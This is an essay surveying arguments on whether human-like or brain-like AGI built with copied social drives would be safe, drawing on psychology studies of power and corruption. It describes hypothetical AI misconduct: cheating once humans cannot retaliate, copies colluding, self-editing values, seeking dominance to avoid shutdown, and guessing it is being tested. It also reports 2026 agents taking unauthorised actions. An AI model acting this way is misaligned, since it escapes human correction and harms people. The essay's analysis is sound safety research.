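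so the robot visits her if *a* is above about 0.58. Its makers choose 1, to be safe, and for years all goes well. Then a chemist invents a drug that gives 100 units of pleasure. Now *a* would have to be above about 8.1, and the robot reaches for the drug. The numbers are invented, and Byrnes expects approval to work partly through pride and self-image, not as a simple sum. But he also says that nobody knows the right setting.

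Another problem with approval is that seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes's favourite idea so far is a machine that dislikes being confused and so comes to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it, even when people don't want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

### Could a mind grow up without social drives?

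Jilk, Herd and colleagues would question whether the bakery's machine could exist, because they think social drives may be essential to intelligence. A child's early interest in other people shapes many of the concepts she later reasons with, and a machine without that interest might never become generally intelligent. If so, it might be impossible to build the most frightening kind of brain-like AGI, one that is brilliant but indifferent to people.

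Byrnes finds their paper generally reasonable, but some other drive might contribute to intelligence in the same way. Curiosity might, because people are among the most complicated and informative things a young machine could study. Greed might also do so, once the machine had learned that people control the money.

Being interested in people is also different from caring about them. Poker players, for example, watch their opponents' faces closely to win their money. A machine with a drive to attend to faces and voices might have everything it needed to learn language without any wish to be kind. Jilk and colleagues argue plausibly that a mind that learns through company needs some reason to seek company, but their case that the reason has to be affection is much weaker.

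LLMs learned language without an infant's social drives, so those drives aren't necessary for that part of intelligence. But the models learned from text written by people who did have them, and learning language without such text might be much harder for a machine.

### Motives that mammals share

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay propose thinking of human values as a combination of motives that people share with other mammals, human powers of thought, and thousands of years of culture. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

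These systems are an attractive starting point because scientists can study them directly in animals, whereas nobody can experiment on the origins of the human idea of justice. A machine that learned values by observing people could also use the mammalian list as a first guess. If it saw a father run into the road after his daughter, it could start from the assumption that parents protect their young instead of considering every possible explanation.

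However, understanding a motive doesn't give a machine that motive, and engineers who installed all seven motives would also install rage. Mammalian care is also narrow. A male mouse may be gentle with his own pups but kill another male's. Most of what people hope for from a safe AGI, such as fairness to strangers and respect for other people's choices, would have to come from what humans add to these mammalian motives. Starting with mammals might therefore explain why human values motivate people, but it wouldn't settle who should benefit from those values.

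The underlying science may not be solid either. In 2018 Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron called for a systematic effort to repeat the most important experiments in this field before anyone relied on them for AI safety.

### Psychopaths, twins and orphanages

People differ in their drives and in their upbringing, so human differences offer a rough test of how much each one matters.

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes shallow emotion, lack of remorse and indifference to others' suffering. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, which means that each accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in the other. If intelligence brought concern for others with it, psychopaths should be markedly less intelligent than other people.

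Psychopaths don't seem to lack the ability to share feelings, either. Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands touching each other lovingly or painfully. The offenders showed less activity than other men in the regions that respond when a person is touched in these ways himself. When the researchers asked them to feel with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared, so they could share the feelings but didn't do so unprompted. This fits Byrnes's view that concern for others needs a motive as well as an understanding of what others feel. It doesn't show that a mind could develop with no social drives, because psychopaths still enjoy company, admiration and power over others.

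Studies of twins suggest that genes influence these motives. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait had a correlation of 0.7 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of its heritability would be twice the difference:

2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6, or 60 per cent

Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used a more careful version of this method on nearly 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins. They estimated a heritability of 67 per cent for extreme callousness and lack of emotion, as rated by teachers. They found no sign that growing up in the same home made twins more alike in these traits.

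Heritability measures how much of the difference between people comes from their genes, not how much of a trait is innate. Having two legs is innate, but its heritability is close to zero, because nearly everyone has genes for two legs and most people with fewer have had an accident. A social drive that every human shared wouldn't show up in a twin study. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that fairly small genetic differences can change how much a child cares about others. Engineers who got a few settings slightly wrong might therefore end up with a very different character from the one they wanted.

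Upbringing still matters. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, despite having little or no contact with those mothers. But this inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child.

Severe deprivation shows what happens when children with ordinary drives get almost no social contact. In Romania around 1990, many infants lived in institutions where staff fed them but rarely held or talked to them. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children adopted by British families, most of them from such institutions. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Many of those who had stayed longer still had social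 difficulties as young adults, such as being too friendly with strangers or having trouble reading other people, even though their intelligence scores had largely caught up. About a fifth of the children who had stayed longer had no problems at any assessment.

Families might have chosen the healthier infants, but a second study avoided that problem. In Bucharest, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah randomly assigned 136 institutionalised children to foster care or the usual care. At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group and 73 in the usual-care group. In early adolescence, the boys who had gone to foster homes were also less callous than those who had not, but the researchers found no difference among girls.

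These children presumably had the usual range of innate drives, so drives alone don't guarantee normal social development. The results also partly support Jilk and colleagues, since children who lacked human contact fell behind intellectually as well. But the institutions also deprived children of food, play and stimulation, and the later recovery in intelligence suggests the link is loose.

Good care can't replace missing drives. Byrnes points out that people sometimes raise wolves or chimpanzees in loving homes, and somebody often ends up badly injured. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a machine built to maximise paperclips would still do so if loving parents raised it. A child responds to affection because of how her brain is built, and engineers would have to build that response into a machine.

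Byrnes therefore expects a well-behaved AGI to need both suitable innate drives and suitable experience. He gives less weight to childhood than Jilk does, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning afterward. It might settle into whatever conduct suited its drives in the real world, much as grown children who move to a distant city drop habits their parents taught them. He still thinks childhood matters, because a young AGI might do something irreversible, or rewrite itself, before later experience could correct it.

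A human upbringing would also be slow. If a brain-like AGI could run at 1,000 times human speed, 20 years of experience would take about a week. But 5,000 hours of live conversation with people would add another 30 weeks, even without breaks, and companies in a hurry would be tempted to leave the conversation out. Byrnes suggests that the machine could learn mostly from sped-up videos, labeled to show which characters deserved admiration, but nobody knows whether this would work.

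### What a partial copy leaves out

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that neuromorphic AI, which copies only some features of the human brain, might be especially unsafe. The main reason to trust an exact copy of a decent person is that it would share her values. A partial copy might not share them, and it could be less safe than an AI that copies nothing from her.

Byrnes compares two arguments for trusting a social-instinct AGI. If the machine were within the human range in every respect, its makers could look at how people behave and expect the same from it. If it were outside that range in even one important respect, they would need a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral conduct, which nobody has. He thinks any real AGI would be outside the range, since it probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, and its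 makers would be unlikely to recover all of the social circuitry. He suggests a realistic hope might be to understand the 20 per cent of that circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour.

The missing 20 per cent of behaviour could be what restrains the rest. The care robot, for example, was dangerous because its sympathy, one of the best human motives, outweighed its wish for approval. A machine could also differ from humans in what it treats as a person. Human drives respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, and people mostly learn to apply them to other people and not to dolls. A machine that detects people slightly differently might feel nothing for humans, or might treat teddy bears as people and spend a hospital's budget on them.

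Commercial pressure also affects which parts of the brain engineers copy first. The cortex's learning methods would make a machine more capable, which a company could sell. The circuits behind compassion are harder to find and would earn much less. A partial copy is therefore likely to have human abilities without human sympathies, which is probably the best reason to take Bostrom's warning seriously.

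An incomplete copy isn't necessarily dangerous, though. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble human ones, as long as they make it behave safely whenever it actually has a chance to do something dangerous. The essay acknowledges that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, such as an AI that looks for harmful plans its principles happen not to forbid. On this view, engineers could use the parts of the human design they understood and fill the gaps with something else. But they would have to show that the result was safe through testing and analysis, and could no longer cite the good conduct of the people they had copied as evidence.

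### Kindness by imitation

Imitation learning might produce human-like conduct without anyone having to write a reward function for kindness. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a very advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took over the world and wiped people out would therefore be imitating people very badly, and better training should make that less likely.

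They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, Yudkowsky argues that a good predictor may need an internal part that decides what to think about. That part would have the goal of making accurate predictions, and might try to seize the world's computers to improve them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to think it could affect the world. For example, a program that predicts what a chess commentator will say next might have a part that chooses whether to examine the queen or the king. Its choices have only ever affected the calculation that followed, and its job is over once the program makes its prediction. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect only calculations. The theory that they also move objects on Earth is more complicated, and nothing in the part's experience supports it.

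This is a good answer for a program that only predicts. It is less reassuring for a system that sends emails and learns from the results, because it would find that its choices do affect the world. "Existentially safe" is also a low standard, since the paper's argument would still hold for a perfect imitation of a swindler, which would swindle people.

Byrnes agrees that imitation makes LLMs safer, but he thinks this benefit is tied to their inability to go far beyond what people already know. Anyone who wants new discoveries will have to add some other kind of learning, and may lose that safety.

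He adds that this kind of imitation is very different from how people imitate each other. An LLM in training turns examples into behaviour automatically. Whom a teenager imitates depends on her own drives. She copies the classmate she admires and avoids dressing like the one she despises. The same would be true of a brain-like AGI, so surrounding it with good people would help only if its reward function made it want to be like them.

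Developers also train current LLMs with reinforcement learning, but in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that this has changed them less than people think. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model that has only imitated people gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It will practically never solve the problem. If further training raises the figure to 95 per cent, it will succeed about 36 per cent of the time. The model will look transformed, although it could already perform each step some of the time. Byrnes also notes that people can still mostly read the reasoning that models write out. If reinforcement learning had rebuilt the models' thinking from the ground up, he would expect this reasoning to baffle people as much as a professor's notes would have baffled her as a teenager.

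One reader objected that a small change can still matter enormously. Giving a model a different goal takes very little information, far less than teaching it what every bakery is famous for. Byrnes mostly agreed, but replied that some goals also come from human text, as when a model continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. He knew of no way to calculate how quickly further training would erode a model's good behaviour. The objection seems right, because a system's safety depends much more on what it is trying to do than on how much of its knowledge came from people. In 2026 AI companies reported several cases in which agents built on language models took unauthorised actions, so initial training on human text has not been enough to keep such systems within their limits.

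## Whether human restraint survives power and modification

Even if engineers overcame these difficulties and built a machine with human motives, including social drives, they would still face what Sotala and Yampolskiy call the "safe *Homo sapiens*" problem, which is that nobody has found a way to make people reliably safe. Most people treat others decently, but they have little power, their neighbours can stop them, and nobody can rewrite their brains. A human-like AGI could have none of these limits.

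### How a decent mind can go wrong

Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that small variations from the human norm could produce unwelcome values, and they point out that fairly minor injuries can change how a person behaves. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a schoolteacher who began making sexual advances to a child while a tumour was growing at the front of his brain. The urges went away after surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. The man knew throughout that his behaviour was wrong. A machine with a similar fault might answer an examiner's moral questions correctly and still behave badly.

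Changing the brain's chemistry can also change character. Many people with Parkinson's disease take drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and to learn from reward. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping in 17 per cent of those taking these drugs, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The researchers didn't assign the drugs at random, but such problems often fade when doctors reduce the dose. More than four in five patients on the drugs had no such problem, so human character can withstand some interference with the reward system. Engineers modifying a human-like mind would need to know in advance which changes its character could withstand.

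A mind can also reach an alarming conclusion without malfunctioning. The survey cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms a person. He reasons that if a woman exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and let humanity die out.

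Most people reject this argument, so a copy of a typical person probably would too. But the argument comes from concern about suffering, so a more compassionate machine might be more receptive to it. Benatar doesn't propose to force anyone, and he has no means to. If a very powerful machine agreed with him, only its respect for people's choices would keep it from forcing them. The survey also cites Eric Dietrich, a co-author of *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, who once argued that people should build machines with humanity's better qualities and then leave the world to them. A machine persuaded by this might consider itself a suitable heir.

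### Why cooperation depends on needing each other

Some researchers hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine would cooperate with people because cooperation would benefit it. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that this reasoning assumes two parties of similar strength. Suppose a machine and a town trade every month for a year. Honest trade earns the machine 3 units a month, and cheating earns it 5. If the town can retaliate, it stops trading after the machine first cheats, and the machine earns only 1 unit a month after that.

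| What the machine does | Total if the town can retaliate | Total if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Trades honestly all year | 36 | 36 |
| Cheats only in the last month | 38 | 38 |
| Cheats from the first month | 16 | 60 |

A selfish machine dealing with people who can retaliate does best by behaving well until their dealings end. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this kind of strategy "Machiavellian tit-for-tat", and they think humans are strongly disposed to it. Once people can't retaliate, the machine has no selfish reason to be honest. Several AGIs of equal strength might deal fairly with one another and still exploit people together. They might let outsiders inspect them to win trust, but only while they needed the outsiders more than the outsiders needed them.

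A machine that cared about the town would count the town's losses as well as its own gains, and could stay honest without any threat. Copying human social drives is meant to produce this kind of care, so it makes sense to ask how people with those drives behave when others can't retaliate.

### What experiments on power have found

The survey cites three studies to show that power makes people treat others worse. In the oldest, David Kipnis (1972) had 28 business students each manage four workers, who were in fact imaginary. Some managers could raise or cut pay and dismiss people, while the rest could only use persuasion. The workers' output was the same for every manager. The managers with more power tried more often to influence their workers, thought less of the workers' work, took credit for it, and preferred to keep their distance.

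For the claim about compassion, the survey relies on a study by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008). They paired up 118 students who were strangers and had them tell each other about painful experiences. Students who had rated themselves as more powerful felt less distress and compassion at their partner's suffering. But the researchers only measured the students' sense of power and didn't give them any, so being less sensitive to others might make someone feel powerful, rather than the other way round.

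The study cited to show that power leads people to ignore social norms is even weaker support. In *Breaking the Rules to Rise to Power* (2011), van Kleef and colleagues mainly tested how rule-breakers look to other people. Participants who watched a man put his feet on a café chair and drop ash on the ground thought he was more powerful than a man who behaved politely. This helps explain how rude people gain influence, but it doesn't show that having power causes such behavior.

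Later research has been mixed. In one well-known finding, people became worse at taking another person's perspective after writing about a time when they had power. The Many Labs 3 project (2016) failed to reproduce this effect, which it tested along with nine others on 2,696 students from 20 universities and colleges and 737 people online. Judith Hall and colleagues' (2015) meta-analysis of about a hundred studies found no general tendency for people with more power or status to read others less accurately. A human-like AGI might therefore still understand people well after it gained power, but whether it would still treat them well is a separate question.

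In two experiments with money, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had three followers instead of one, and when they had more options. In the second, with 240 people, honest participants behaved better at first, but over time their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This is troubling for anyone who hopes to make AGI safe by copying an honest person.

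Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found more hopeful evidence. In an experiment and a survey of working adults, feeling powerful was associated with less selfishness among people with a strong moral identity. In the experiment, 102 students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then could each take up to 10 points from a shared pool. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 points, while those who cared a great deal took about 5.5. Power may partly bring out the character a person already has.

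These experiments gave participants little power. They controlled small sums or merely remembered being in charge, and each experiment ended within a day. Outside the laboratory, power lasts for years and the stakes are larger. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used government audits to compare Brazilian mayors who could run for re-election with mayors who had reached their term limit. Those who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less. All the mayors had similar powers, so the difference suggests how much good conduct can depend on needing other people.

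Until 2002, immunity protected United Nations diplomats in New York from having to pay parking fines, so their parking tested how people behave without legal penalties. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from some countries collected large numbers of unpaid tickets, while those from others, such as Norway, had none. When the city gained the right to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent. Conscience was enough to restrain some diplomats, but most of the violations stopped only when there was a penalty.

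These findings support a moderate version of the survey's objection. Much ordinary decency depends on facing consequences, though power doesn't corrupt everyone and people's values affect how they use it. Nobody knows how the corrupting effect would grow with much greater power, because no human has ever been so powerful that nobody else could stop them. People who gain power have also usually sought it, so the record of human rulers may exaggerate how badly a machine would behave if its makers gave it power it hadn't sought.

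### Copies, speed and edits

A human-like mind running as software would differ from any person in ways that weaken several restraints. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) lists some of these differences: AGIs could copy themselves easily and improve themselves fast, they would have no kinship ties like those of animals, and they would not age and die on the same timescale as animals.

Copying removes the need for accomplices. A person who wants to seize power needs many others to help, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. Suppose a plot needs 50 people and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away. The chance that all keep quiet is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. If the plotters are 50 copies of one mind, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance is close to 95 per cent. This likeness would help if the original would never join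 a plot, since her copies would probably refuse too, but it makes safety depend on one person's character.

Law is also less effective against a mind that can be copied than against a person, because locking up one copy does little to the rest. J. Storrs Hall, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, suggests giving an AGI some self-interest because a creature without any is difficult to punish. Self-interest would help only if the AGI regarded the punishment of one copy as its own, or if the authorities could reach all the copies.

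Speed makes enforcement harder. At 1,000 times human speed, an AGI would experience nearly three years in the day it took police to get a warrant. Speed also weakens the evidence for trusting an emulation, because even a 40-year record of good conduct would cover less time than the emulation experienced in its first 15 days.

Death limits what any one ruler can do, and successors sometimes undo a tyrant's work. An AGI that didn't age could keep its position indefinitely. But Hall includes long planning horizons among the features that should make an AGI more moral, because a machine that expects to deal with others for centuries has more to lose from a bad reputation. As with the town, this incentive works only while the machine still needs their trust.

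Editing an AGI's mind has no close human equivalent. Someone who feels guilty about taking a bribe can make excuses, but she can't simply turn the guilt down. An AGI with access to its own settings might do so, or its owner might do it to get more work out of the machine. Yampolskiy and Fox's example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, suggests that a mind with good values would reject such an edit. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander describes a harder case. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he could do so much good with the money. When he gets the offer again, he has slightly less reason to refuse because the first pill has changed him. Gandhi can protect himself by committing to a limit in advance, but he needs somebody else to enforce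 it.

Ordinary learning could do the same damage more slowly. Minai warns that an AGI's "factory settings" for good behaviour could fade as it kept learning, or that the AGI could choose to remove them.

Running the mind as software would also give engineers some advantages. They could restore an earlier copy if the machine's character changed. They could also put test copies in charge of a simulated country to see how power changed them, which nobody can do with a candidate for president. These tests would depend on the copies not guessing that the country was simulated.

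### Improving a mind without changing its values

Even well-meant changes could go wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the messiness of human cognition would make it hard to keep a machine's values beneficial while modifying it. For example, new skills could upset the competition between coalitions in LIDA. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Herd*, describes a project planned in the mid-2010s that would have examined this problem by studying two kinds of change in a simple brain-style system as it learned. In motivational drift, the system's motives move away from the ones it started with, and in representational drift, its concepts change.

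An AI's motives can change, and so can the concepts those motives depend on. A nursing robot given a motive to protect patients could gradually come to care more about keeping the ward quiet. It could also keep the same motive while its concept of a patient narrowed to people who were likely to recover. An engineer who checked only the strength of the motive would miss the second problem.

Caution about such changes slows improvement. A design that is easier to modify may become more powerful, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that close copies of the brain could be hard to upgrade. Suppose two AGIs start out equally capable. One improves by 10 per cent a month. The other is human-like, and its makers check its character after every change, so it improves by only 2 per cent a month. After three years the first is about 31 times as capable as it was at the start, and the second about twice.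 The human-like AGI may still be kind, but it can no longer protect anyone from its rival. Some advantages over people may also require a very unhuman architecture.

This last objection applies to any careful design, human-like or not, because careful developers may lose to careless ones. But customers and governments might prefer a slower system they trust, or laws might require the same checks of every developer. The objection is more serious for an emulation than for brain-like AGI, whose engineers could leave out much of the brain's clutter.

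### Copying only the good parts

Supporters of the human-like route have anticipated most of these problems. In a passage headed "Are Humans Safe?", Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people fight wars, favour their own group, and use mental shortcuts that leave them open to manipulation. They accept that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults along with its strengths. They recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception, cooperation, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want). They think this selection is easiest when copying the brain's goals and algorithms. They suggest that tools for interpreting and steering complex systems might eventually make it possible in a detailed simulation of a whole brain, but they call this speculative.

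Selection works well for a feature like robust vision, which engineers can test by itself and which has little to do with ambition. The social features are harder to separate into good and bad. Theory of mind helps a nurse comfort a patient, but it also helps a swindler choose a victim. Cooperation may be connected with hostility to outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated early human groups and found that self-sacrifice for the group and hostility to other groups were each unlikely to evolve alone but could evolve together. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution, so they might still separate the two, but they would first have to discover whether the same brain circuits produce both.

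Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves reply similarly to the objection about abuse of power. They think engineers could plausibly design human-like AGIs to avoid such problems, though they don't say how. One difficulty is that a taste for power may not be a separate part that an engineer could remove. Minai holds that any generally intelligent agent needs basic drives such as self-preservation, and that these give rise to more specific ones, including dominance-seeking. If he is right, a machine built without any wish to dominate might still develop one after noticing that powerful agents are harder to switch off.

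### As reliable as a living agent

Minai argues that people should stop expecting perfect safety from any AGI and that the best they can achieve is "bounded alignment", meaning that the agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. The name refers to bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers have to settle for good-enough choices. He would expect about as much from an AGI as from well-behaved people and trained animals.

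Minai concludes that designers must give up some safety to get a useful machine, because usefulness and obedience conflict. A robot attendant in a nursing home, for example, would constantly meet situations that its makers hadn't foreseen. To be useful, it would need to set its own sub-goals, imagine what might happen, revise its plans and keep learning. The same abilities would let it deceive people, disobey them and do harm. A robot without these abilities might be safer, but it would keep stopping to ask for instructions.

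He would still try to improve the odds, mainly by making AGI more like living things. People and machines could then understand each other better, and some features that make a machine easier to align could be innate. Like Goertzel and Pitt, he wants moral lessons to match the machine's stage of development, and he would start them as soon as training begins. He compares present methods, which train a powerful model first and correct it afterwards, to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He wants the machine to have a conscience so deep that it would find violating or erasing its values intolerable, though he admits that even this could fail under stress or bad influences, as people's consciences do.

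Minai is probably right that nobody can guarantee the conduct of an agent that keeps learning in an open world. But his standard limits how often an AGI misbehaves without limiting how much harm it does. Suppose a million copies of a machine each make 1,000 decisions a day, and 99.99 per cent are acceptable. That leaves 100,000 unacceptable decisions every day. People could live with this if the worst of them is a rude remark, but they might not if one is an attempt to take over a power grid. Society tolerates imperfect people because one person can usually do only limited damage before others step in. By Minai's own account, AGIs would escape many of the limits that make this tolerance reasonable. He expects that testing and control will not keep such agents in line, and says that people must either accept the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

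### A co-author's second thoughts

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (Jilk et al., 2017) made the case for human-like AGI, but one of its co-authors, Seth Herd, has since become much less optimistic. Herd, who spent about 23 years modelling the brain before turning to AI safety full time, says in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (Herd, 2025) that he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its rather optimistic conclusions. He had only half accepted those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors.

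In a comment under the post, he gives two reasons why he thinks the paper's framing is no longer adequate for aligning AGI, even fairly human-like AGI. First, such an AGI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. Second, people aren't well aligned outside their particular social setting, which an AGI wouldn't share. Better neuroscience could solve the first problem, but the second would remain even if engineers copied every instinct perfectly.

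Herd supports the second reason with the history of slavery and genocide. He thinks psychopaths help start such atrocities, but many ordinary people then join in. Some persuade themselves that the victims are not really human or started the conflict, so they can go on thinking of themselves as good. Others know it is wrong but fear what will happen to their families if they refuse. On this account, when a society goes wrong, atrocities can be helped by the wish for approval and the love of family, two of the motives that supporters of human-like AGI would most like to copy. One reader replied that an LLM has no peer group to pressure it. That may be true of a chatbot, but thousands of AGIs working together could form a peer group.

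His co-author Jilk has kept to the original approach, and Herd has not entirely abandoned human-likeness. He writes on his profile page that he increasingly suspects people should build "parahuman" agents out of language models, partly because such agents reason in English that people can read. He would make following instructions their central goal, so that people could correct them, and would not rely on them to have human values. He thinks this could probably work until the agents were about as capable and independent as a person, after which "it gets really dicey". Whoever gave the instructions would also control the agents' power, and he acknowledges that selfish people could use it to seize control.
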